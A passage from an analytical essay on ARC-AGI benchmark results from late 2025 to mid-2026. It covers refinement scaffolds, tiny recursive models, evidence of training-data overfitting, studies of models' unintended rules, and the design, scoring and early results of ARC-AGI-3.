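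The strongest evidence that the scaffold wasn't solely responsible for the gains came on December 11, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 52.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, with no outside refinement system. GPT-5.2 Thinking came within about a point of Poetiq's score at a sixteenth of the price. In November, Gemini 3 Pro without a scaffold had already outscored the systems that Pang and Berman built two months earlier.

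Scaffolds may still have been useful with GPT-5.2, though. On December 25 Poetiq reported 75% with GPT-5.2 on the public tasks, for under $8 per task. In November it had reported more than 60% on the public tasks, before scoring 54% in the official test on hidden tasks. Part of the difference between 54% and 75% may be due to the different task sets, since models can have seen public tasks in training.

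A later experiment separates the two contributions more cleanly. Imbue (2026), an AI company, ran one refinement system with identical prompts on several models:

| Model | Alone (%) | With Imbue's system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not given here | 95 |

The scaffold added 22 points to one model and 27 to another. With the same scaffold, the choice of model changed the score by 61 points. Gemini 3 Flash without a scaffold scored the same as Kimi K2.5 with one. So the scaffold and the model both matter, but a scaffold evidently needs a model that can already sometimes come up with roughly the right idea.

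The line between models and refinement systems is also blurry, since reasoning models do some refining on their own. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage of reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 flags that a solution might not meet all the constraints and proposes looking at alternatives. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000 to solve the same task. ARC Prize expected companies to build more refinement loops into their services. Customers would then be unable to tell a better model from one with a hidden scaffold. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose how GPT-5.2 Pro works.

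The autumn's results were mixed evidence for the claim that progress needs explicit symbolic components. In Pang's and Poetiq's systems, which led the field for a while, a neural network proposes a program, and an ordinary computer runs it and finds the errors. This is at least partly the kind of hybrid that Marcus had asked for. But Berman's loop did well with instructions in English, and OpenAI described GPT-5.2 Thinking as a chain-of-thought model, meaning one that reasons in text. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, running programs helped on these puzzles but wasn't necessary.

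In June, ARC Prize attributed the low scores to limitations that all reasoning models shared. In December, it conceded that accuracy on puzzles of this format was now mainly a matter of engineering. It still thought that efficiency needed new science and that AGI needed new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. But its conclusion about AGI now rested on different grounds, including a suspicion that part of the rise came from ARC data in the models' training.

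### The competition and the very small networks

While the commercial models improved, the annual competition tested what contestants could do with very little computation. Each entry had a budget of $50 for 120 tasks. Chollet and colleagues count 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries between March and November. NVARC, a team made up of NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won with 24.03% at $0.20 per task. The next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%, and no team reached the 85% required for the Grand Prize.

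NVIDIA emphasized that the team had beaten far larger and more expensive models by fine-tuning one with only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). When the competition closed on November 3, this was true of commercial models used on their own, but Pang's system had scored slightly higher than the winning entry on the semi-private set. Two weeks later Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher, at four times the cost of the winning entry.

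NVARC's model was also specialized in a way that Gemini 3 Pro presumably was not. The team generated large numbers of artificial puzzles to train it, and the system trained further on each test puzzle's demonstrations before answering. In Chollet's terms, some of the system's skill came from practice. The competition allows this, but the score is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from a model built for other purposes.

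Other researchers built much smaller models. In June, Sapient, a Singapore research lab, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. Sapient reported a score of 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and credited a design modelled on the brain, in which a slow module plans and a fast module handles details. Its paper on the model drew millions of views on social media.

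ARC Prize then tested the model on hidden tasks and examined which of its components mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. When the testers replaced the brain-inspired, two-module design with an ordinary network of the same size, the score on the public tasks stayed within about 5 points of the original, so the two modules explained little of the model's performance.

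HRM also has a refinement loop, which was much less publicized but explained more of its score. The model feeds its draft answer back into itself and improves it several times. Allowing one round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. A network trained with many rounds of revision scored more than 15 points higher even when it had to answer in a single pass.

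Sapient had trained HRM on the demonstrations of 960 tasks, including the 400 in the test. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from training on the test puzzles' own demonstrations. ARC Prize described this as memorizing solutions to specific tasks, but it was not cheating, because the network never saw the answers to the test grids. It learned each puzzle's rule from the demonstrations, as a person does.

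However, HRM learned in a very restricted way. When it answers, it receives the test grid and a label for the puzzle but not the demonstrations, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with which label. It can't solve a puzzle with a new label until someone trains it again.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the approach in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won the competition's first prize for papers. TRM is a single network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another prize-winning entry, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and starts each puzzle from random values, with no earlier training. It looks for the most compact description of the puzzle, and it solved 20% of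 the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) raised the same question about TRM that ARC Prize had raised about HRM. They pointed out that nobody had established how much of TRM's performance came from its design, how much from extra computation at test time, and how much from built-in assumptions about the tasks. Such assumptions are easy to overlook. For example, HRM's designers trained it on rotated and recoloured copies of each puzzle, which built in the assumption that a rule usually still holds after those changes. A person would have to know or guess this.

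These networks show that a system can solve part of the test without language, knowledge of the world or any ability outside grid puzzles. A score of 8% on ARC-AGI-2, or 45% on ARC-AGI-1, is therefore poor evidence of general ability, both for TRM and for the commercial models that were scoring at that level in the summer. The networks do not show that large models were unnecessary. TRM's 8% was close to the best commercial score in June, but by December it was far behind Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and no small network came near 54%.

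A skeptic might argue that narrow systems could also have reached the higher scores. That is possible, but nobody had demonstrated it by the end of 2025. If narrow systems could do so, passing would be weaker evidence of generality, but failing would still count against a system that is supposed to be general.

### Bouchard's forecast at its deadline

Bouchard followed up on her footnote in January 2026, in a comment under the same post. She noted that the top score had indeed ended the year below 60%, "although only by 6%", and that Musk's prediction of AGI in 2025 had been wrong. She was right by the standard of the leaderboard she had recommended, which counts only results on hidden tasks. If results on public tasks had counted, Poetiq's 75%, announced a week before the deadline, would have put the top score above 60%.

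She did not discuss the size of the rise, from the 3% in the title of her post to 54%. In May she had described progress as slow or non-existent, which was no longer true of ARC-AGI-2. By her own rule from April, the December results should count as incremental progress toward AGI.

She instead questioned whether the scores could be trusted. She wrote that she did not know whether AI companies were training on their own versions of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and suggested that a benchmark may become less meaningful the more a company focuses on it. This fits her April objection to special training for the puzzles. She now thought one of the best measures would be whether AI can do economically valuable work in real settings, where results are hard to game. She was also looking forward to ARC-AGI-3 because its tasks would be interactive and more varied.

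## October 2025 to March 2026: whether the higher scores showed generalization

ARC Prize had already published some evidence of special training when Bouchard raised the possibility. The question became more important in February, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% in November, and the average person scores 60%.

Skeptics could no longer point to failure, but they reasonably argued that a model can produce a correct answer without using the abstract rule the puzzle's designer had in mind. It may have been trained on very similar puzzles, or it may have relied on an accidental regularity in the demonstrations that also produces the right grid.

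### The colour code in Gemini's reasoning

ARC Prize concluded from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. Models usually receive ARC grids as digits, and ARC Prize's test prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours, but the reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These are the colours ARC uses for 3 and 6. Assigning ARC's ten colours to the digits at random would match both only once in 90 tries on average.

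That is very likely true, but it doesn't show much. A model could learn the colour code from the public tasks, or from years of online discussion about them, without seeing any hidden tasks. The excerpt also comes from one model and doesn't indicate how many points the familiarity added. ARC Prize said it could not tell whether companies had done this on purpose, and Chollet and colleagues wrote in January that they could not measure the size of the effect.

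They called the problem knowledge-dependent overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, which a hidden test set will reveal. The newer kind would raise scores on the hidden set too, if the hidden tasks resemble the public ones closely enough. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way this could happen. A company has a model generate and solve puzzles in the ARC style, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, almost any hidden task will be close to one the model has trained on, leaving little to work out during the test. NVARC had openly used artificial puzzles for training.

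ARC Prize still considered the progress real. In its view, this kind of practice helps only because reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks somewhat different from what they know. Its complaint is that training may have reduced how far the models had to generalize.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute ran experiments to follow up on her question about o3's abstractions, and released the results in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* The group later expanded and renamed the paper, and Mitchell lists the new version as accepted for NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference.

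*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC format that Mitchell and two co-authors had published in 2023. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, and each is based on one of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside". The models received the grids as either digits or images, with or without the ability to run Python code. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and had to state its rule in words as well as produce the grid.

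The researchers then graded the rules by hand. They counted a rule as intended if it captured the abstraction the puzzle was about, as unintended if it fitted all the demonstrations in some other way, and as incorrect if it did not fit them. A second person reviewed each grade, and the team discussed the doubtful cases. When four team members independently graded a sample of 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

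In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. The rule fits the demonstrations and gives the right answer on the test grid, but only because of the digits that happen to stand for the colours, so someone looking at the coloured version could not see the pattern.

The table shows results for models that received digits and could run Python, at a medium reasoning setting. The last four columns divide each solver's correct grids, in percent.

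| Solver | Grids correct (%) | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not gradable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

More than a quarter of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people, the share was about 7%, or 9% excluding rules the researchers could not grade. The models did worst on puzzles about which object lies on top of another. On those puzzles, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, and few mentioned depth.

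This is good evidence that o3's accuracy overstated how often it reasoned as the designers intended. The comparison between o3 and people is less clear than it looks, however, because the people saw coloured images while the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would be misled by the same numerical patterns. Beger and colleagues answer that they are disputing a different claim, that high scores on digits show humanlike abstraction. That is fair, but it leaves open how much of the difference comes from the format.

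The gap also depends on how people's unclear or missing rules are counted. Over all 480 puzzles, o3 produced both the right grid and the intended rule 55% of the time. The figure for people is between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of those unclear or missing rules were the intended ones.

In the same data, o3's grid was correct 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. Exact grading therefore rejects nearly half of the answers produced by such shortcuts, even on easy puzzles, so a model that relied on them heavily would struggle to reach 77% on a hard test.

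The study tested earlier models, including o3, which had scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting. The rules o3 used on ConceptARC therefore cannot explain how later models scored 54% or 77%. It is not known whether those models used fewer unintended rules, but the same method could test this.

With images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. Without Python, none of the models got more than 7% of the grids right. With Python, o3 got 29% right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Gemini stated the intended rule for 24% and got only 6% right. The models often understood the puzzle but misread details such as the size of the grid. A skeptic who cited the low image scores as proof that models cannot abstract would also be relying too heavily on accuracy, which Mitchell's group warns against.

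Mitchell put the study in a wider context in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her account of her December 2025 NeurIPS keynote. She compared AI testing with the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until a psychologist showed that it was reading the questioner's face. She also distinguished contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions, from "approximate retrieval", in which it pieces together an answer from similar questions. She recommended control experiments like those psychologists run on infants and animals. She complained that people who publish such "killjoy" results are called "AI skeptics" or "AI deniers" and told that the field is moving too fast for negative results to matter.

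### Replacing the digits with symbols

Her group ran one such control on ARC-AGI-2. Many of the unintended rules had used the numerical values of the digits, so Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on the digit version of the public evaluation tasks and twice on the symbol version.

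| Test | Digits (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2 | 63.2 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8 | 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5 | 16.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5 | 13.5 |

The scores with digits are far below GPT-5.2's official 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, at least partly because the model ran at medium effort instead of its highest setting. The researchers call the experiment preliminary. They conclude that training on ARC tasks overfitted GPT-5.2 to the usual digits, and that its scores with digits overestimate its more general ability.

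The drop is real enough, since it appears in all four comparisons, but there is another possible cause. Models see arrays of numbers constantly in computer code and seldom see arrays of punctuation marks, so symbols might be harder to handle even for a model that had never met an ARC puzzle. One way to separate the two explanations would be to keep the digits and shuffle which colour each one stands for. If that alone lowered the score, familiarity with ARC's own code would be the likely reason. (If it did not, the result would be less informative, because developers often shuffle colours in training.)

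In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and two thirds on ARC-AGI-2 when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. It averaged 15% on ARC-AGI-2 with those symbols, compared with 8.6% for the best result with digits in June 2025. The comparison is rough, because the June score came from hidden tasks and the 15% came from public ones, which the models may have seen. Still, if scores had risen only because models got used to the format, changing the format should have lowered them more.

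### Later tests of the same question

Two studies from later in 2026 tested newer models. In *PotARCin*, published in September, Mitchell and two colleagues asked five models to use each task's rule in five ways: write a program for it, judge whether new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. On the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the models produced the correct grid for 63% to 89% of tasks but passed all five of these other tests on only 21% to 58%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro doing best.

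Some of that gap is to be expected, because a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. But when a model had written a correct program for the rule and still got one of the other tests wrong, its wrong answer matched its own program's output only 21% of the time. In most of these cases, then, the model had stated the right rule but failed to follow it. On 50 new handmade puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. However, the models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and the researchers did not formally measure how hard the new puzzles are for people.

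*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles around the ConceptARC concepts. Eight models with downloadable weights averaged 54% on the original puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Contamination may explain part of this gap, since the originals have been public since 2023, but the new puzzles may also be harder. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of a puzzle's ten test grids 93% of the time and all ten only 23% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that models do not apply rules consistently, but that is hard to distinguish from occasional errors in filling in the grids. A model that had found the correct rule and filled in each grid correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

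Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models, and what they found favours abstraction. The model's internal activity was more similar for puzzles that call for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects. When they compared a puzzle with one that used the same operation and one that used a different operation, the same-operation puzzle was closer 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. Matching the puzzles for appearance barely lowered the figure. The researchers have not shown that the model uses this structure to produce its answers, but a system that had only stored surface patterns would be less likely to have it.

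### What memorized answers cannot explain

The scores are very unlikely to have risen because the models had memorized the answers, which is the simplest version of the contamination argument. The companies' servers receive the hidden tasks during testing, but not the answers. A company would have had to find the puzzles in its records, solve them and train on the solutions. Several companies would have had to do this, because xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all posted large gains within about half a year. Later in 2026, a system running offline, where nothing can leak through a company's servers, scored 91.25%.

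Defenders of the scores can also point to falling costs, which show that the models did not improve simply by using more computation. But falling costs are weaker evidence of generalization, because heavy practice lowers them too. A model that has already learned the usual tricks needs less computation to solve each puzzle.

Scores rose across companies, which makes a single leak or secret trick implausible. But this is also limited evidence of generalization, because every company has the same public puzzles and can generate more. ARC Prize notes that all four companies now report ARC scores when they release models, which gives each of them a reason to train on such puzzles.

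The skeptical argument that still holds is that models may have trained on so many ARC-like puzzles that the hidden ones, though new, were of a familiar kind. This is close to Chollet's 2019 warning that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data, and it fits the colour code, the drop with symbols and the unpublished tasks. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the models practised. This is a much narrower claim than the one the near-zero scores had seemed to support, that language models cannot adapt at all. A model that solves most of a set of unseen puzzles, each with its own rule, is adapting to something new, even if it has practised the format. It is still unclear how far beyond its training such a model can adapt, which is closer to Marcus's old point about neural networks.

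By March 2026, ARC Prize had written in *ARC-AGI-3* that current models "excel at reasoning" and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 confirmed this. It considered early detection of this ability the main achievement of its first two tests. But it also believed that overfitting had affected both tests, and it described the models as still dependent on training on particular kinds of task. The paper adds that language models without reasoning at test time still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1.

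After AI systems nearly beat the test, Mitchell wanted more rigorous experiments instead of ever harder benchmarks. ARC Prize decided that hidden tasks must differ in kind from any the public can practise on, and built a new benchmark.

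## March to June 2026: ARC-AGI-3 opens with every frontier model below 1%

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released on March 25, 2026, consists of 135 small video games with no instructions or stated goal. The best commercial model scored 0.37% at release. Two newer models, whose results the Foundation published in May, also scored below 1%.

### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes do not help. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. AI models learn little more from their prompt than that they are playing a game and should try to win.

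According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the games require four abilities. The player has to explore to find information that demonstrations no longer provide, build a model of how the game works, set a goal without being told one, and plan a series of moves to reach it.

The public game cd82 shows how these fit together. The screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small picture. A new player would probably press each key to see what happens. One key turns the container. Another applies paint to a side that depends on which way the container is facing. Once the player knows this, they can guess that the goal is to copy the picture in the corner, and plan to turn the container the right way before each use of the paint. If the level ends, the guess was right, and the same rule will help with level 2.

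The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, counting two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Only 25 of the games are public. The Foundation tests commercial models on a semi-private set of 55 and keeps another 55 for the offline competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so training a model on imitations of the public games should help less than the same approach did on ARC-AGI-2.

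### How people did

The paper reports that 486 people tried candidate games in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. This time the Foundation excluded the sessions of people who skipped hard games to collect more $5 rewards.

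The ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported the result: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Like the panel score for ARC-AGI-2, the 100% follows from the rule for which games were kept. It does not mean that a typical person finishes every game. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April, lists the attempts and successes for each public game, which total 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The hidden games are supposed to be harder.

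### How the score works

The 0.26% measures something else. The Foundation calls it Relative Human Action Efficiency, and computes it in three steps:

```
Level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²
Game score  = weighted average of the level scores
              (level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on)
Total score = average of the game scores
```

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and an agent takes 20. The ratio is one half, which is squared to give a score of 25% for the level. With 100 actions, the agent would score 1%. It scores zero on any level it does not finish. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. To limit costs, the Foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

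The weights reduce the score further for an agent that gets stuck early. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. If the agent in the example finishes only level 1, its score for the game is 25% divided by 21, or about 1.2%.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best of about ten first-time players. On April 14 the ARC Prize Foundation changed this to the median player. It had found that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one very good run partly measured luck. According to the Foundation's scoring documentation, the median covers only people who finished the level. If four people finish, the third-fastest sets the baseline. This makes the new baseline more demanding than a median of everyone who played.

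The Foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player could make up for one weak level by doing better than the baseline on others. (The formula in the paper squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.)

### The scores

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the launch scores. The April scores come from the revised paper, and the May scores from the ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. All scores are percentages on the semi-private set.

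| Model | At launch, March | Revised, April | New models, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 | 0.40 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.20 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | | | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | | 0.18 |

The ranking means very little. Opus 4.6 went from third to first between March and April. GPT-5.4's score fell, which an easier baseline cannot explain, so something else must also have changed. Perhaps the Foundation ran the model again. The newer Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6.

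A score this low could come from a model that understood a few games quickly or from one that understood more of them slowly. If every game had six levels, a model could score 0.37% by finishing only the first level of about four of the 55 games as efficiently as the baseline player, or only the first level of 17 games with twice as many actions as that player.

### What went wrong in the replays

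On May 1 the Foundation published an analysis of 160 replays in which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 played the public games. Its staff wrote down the right strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' written reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three main patterns.

The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but not how the game worked. In the game cd82, Opus knew by step 4 that one key turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another apply paint, but it never combined the two into a plan for copying the picture. In cn04, it discovered that it had to rotate a shape and then place it, but then pursued the wrong kind of overlap and a sign of progress that did not exist.

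The models also mistook the games for others in their training data. GPT-5.5 guessed that ls20 was Breakout, with bricks and a paddle, and wasted its moves testing that idea. In ls20, the player has to carry a symbol across a map and transform it until it matches another object. The models likened other games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban.

In the third pattern, a model finished a level for the wrong reason and carried its mistake into the next one. Opus completed level 1 of ka59 in 37 actions using the theory that a click teleported its character. The game is about matching shapes and pushing them, but level 1 could be completed with the wrong theory. On level 2, Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

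Opus tended to fail by settling on a theory early and keeping it even when it was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but kept generating others instead of acting on it.

These examples are much more informative than the scores, but they have limits. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the Foundation used a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what determined its moves.

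In the human replays of ka59, three of the ten people did not finish level 1 and two finished only that level, so half got no further than Opus. Getting stuck there is therefore weak evidence of a failing specific to AI. Opus compares much worse with people in ar25, a game about mirrored movement. It finished one level, while nine of the ten people finished at least five.

### What people concluded

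The Foundation's own conclusion was mainly about existing systems. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, an interview about the making of the games, Greg Kamradt described it as a falsifiable claim that AGI does not yet exist, because people can solve these problems and AI cannot. He expected the claim to become false one day. Some people in the industry thought it already was, and the interviewer mentions Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as one of them. The ARC-AGI-3 scores count against the view that AGI had been achieved, much as the ARC-AGI-2 scores had counted against Tyler Cowen's claim.

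Kamradt gave two reasons for the low scores. Companies had trained the models heavily for coding, which does not prepare them for tasks this unfamiliar, and the models kept relying on games from their training. Neither reason implies that language models can never do well.

Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the Foundation hired, went much further. He told Push to Talk that he personally believed only a system "built from a completely new paradigm" would master the test. He thought the transformer, the network design behind current language models, probably would not be the reason it succeeded. The system might not even use backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, which he regarded as a way of memorizing. He did not think a big company could solve the benchmark with money and computing power.

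This claim is about language models in general, and it is unusually clear because the success of an ordinary large model would count directly against it. The near-zero scores gave it little support, since they were compatible with both a permanent barrier and the possibility that the models were a year or less away from doing well, as they had been with ARC-AGI-2 in the spring of 2025.

Press accounts made similar leaps. The Neuron, a newsletter quoted in Stephen's Lighthouse's *ARC-AGI-3 = The New AI Intelligence Test Where Every Model Basically Failed*, compared the games to figuring out a new app without a tutorial and wrote that AI can't do that "At all." In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* predicted that the replays would strengthen the case of critics who consider language models to be pattern matchers without real understanding,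 and cited the confusion with Breakout as an illustration. The confusion fits that view, but Opus also correctly read the mirrored movement in ar25, an unfamiliar game, by step 4, which fits it less well.

The cognitive psychologists Ji Y. Son and Alice Xu propose thinking of AI agents in general as "button-pushing explorers" in an essay that first appeared in The Conversation in mid-May and is cited here as republished by Stuff (2026). They begin with the scores, though they date the benchmark to May 1, which was when the Foundation published the replay analysis. Their model comes from earlier neural networks that learned Atari games by trying an action, observing the result and adjusting. Those networks made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, until researchers also rewarded them for reaching something new. They then seemed to plan, although they were still running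 the same loop.

Son and Xu argue that today's agents are fundamentally the same. They write that people can often work out a new environment after a few observations, whereas systems that depend on such loops need to try many actions first. They aim to give the public a rough but useful picture, and it is a good way to counter the idea that an agent's behaviour must reflect humanlike judgment. It is less convincing as an explanation of the scores. The Atari networks learned by changing their internal weights over many attempts, but the models in the replays wrote down theories about the rules and often identified an action's effect within a few moves. They usually struggled later, when they had to combine correct observations or give up a bad theory.

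The skeptics most prominent in the argument about the earlier tests said surprisingly little about ARC-AGI-3. Gary Marcus, who had cited ARC-AGI-2 against GPT-5 the previous August, does not appear to have commented on the new test between March and June. Yarrow Bouchard, who had been looking forward to it, later recommended its leaderboard. An interview with Melanie Mitchell, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), appeared five days after the launch. In his introduction, Riley mentions an AI test that he and Mitchell both used to like and now had mixed feelings about, but he does not name it there.

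### Whether the score hides progress

Critics attacked the scoring as soon as the test came out. In a Hacker News discussion titled *ARC-AGI-3*, the user Tiberium shared a list of objections by scaling01, who writes about AI on X. scaling01 pointed out that the baseline was the second-best player, not an average one, and that the score measures efficiency instead of the number of levels a model finishes. Using admittedly rough assumptions, scaling01 estimated that the median person would score about 27%.

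Nobody had measured the assumptions behind that estimate, and it gives no credit for unfinished games. But the direction is right, since people failed to finish more than half of their attempts at the public games. The announcement compared the efficiency of individual AI models with the share of games that at least two people could finish, and readers could easily have mistaken the two numbers for results on the same scale.

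In a forum post written after the change to the median, momom2 called the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking" and the metric close to binary. P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. There is no evidence that the Foundation did that, and it had described the main idea of the scoring in August 2025, seven months before the launch. The metric is not binary either, because an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline still gets a quarter of the credit. But it is severe, since an agent that finished every level of every game with five times the baseline number of actions would score only 4%.

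Chollet, signing as Francois, answered the objections in the same Hacker News discussion. He wrote that the metric is meant to discount brute force and reward progress beyond the tutorial levels, and that it follows an established measure from robot navigation. That measure, Success weighted by Path Length, is linear, and the Foundation added the squaring. The paper argues that giving half credit for twice the actions would make it harder to tell nearly human play from clearly worse play. Chollet also defended the baseline as "very achievable" and noted that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed.

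The worry about brute force came from an earlier contest. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes the contest, which ran for 30 days in the summer of 2025 on three public and three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small image-processing network that learned during play which actions changed the screen. It finished 18 levels and scored 12.58%, using almost 256,000 actions. Blind Squirrel, which kept a map of the game states it had visited and avoided actions that led nowhere, came second with 13 levels and a score of 6.71%. Both fit Son and Xu's description of a button-pushing explorer far better than Opus or GPT-5.5 does.

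These specialized agents scored many times higher than the frontier models did at the March launch, but on different games and with a preliminary version of the scoring. The Foundation admitted that random search could beat some of the preview games. For the final set, it aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it was more lenient with the opening levels. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

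The preview also shows how much the metric depends on efficiency. Fluxonian, an entry that combined a language model with a purpose-built programming language, finished only five levels but scored 8.04%, more than Blind Squirrel, which finished 13 levels.

At least one frontier model made progress that its score barely reflects. Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement in ar25 and won level 1, but it scored only 0.15% on the game. Because ar25 has eight levels, finishing level 1 at baseline efficiency is worth about 2.8%. The score implies that Opus took a little over four times the baseline number of actions to finish it.

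However, most of the known results reflect failure. Opus scored 0% on cd82 and cn04, and GPT-5.5 scored 0% on ls20. Because of the cutoff at five times the baseline, any finished level would have produced a visible score, so these runs completed no levels in the moves allowed. The objection is right about the metric, but it does not account for the results. The Foundation could have addressed most of the objection by reporting the number of finished levels next to each score, as it had done for the preview.

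### The rule against special harnesses

The other main objection was about the harness, or scaffold, which sets a model's tools and its memory between steps. For the official leaderboard, the Foundation used the same minimal setup for every model, which it calls the standard harness. It supplied no tools, and a model carried forward only the text of its own replies from one turn to the next. Agents in ordinary use, such as coding assistants, can usually run programs and have software that manages long histories. Critics argued that the test withheld software that any working agent would have.

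Kamradt told Push to Talk that the Foundation had to draw a line somewhere and chose the API, the interface through which customers use a model. Whatever a company builds behind that interface counts as part of the model if the public can buy it and the company did not build it specifically for the test. Anything that someone adds in front of the interface may contain human ideas about how to play. In his view, a smarter model needs less of a harness, and AGI would need none. According to The Decoder, Chollet also argued on X that ordinary people need no special preparation for the games, so a general intelligence should not need any either.

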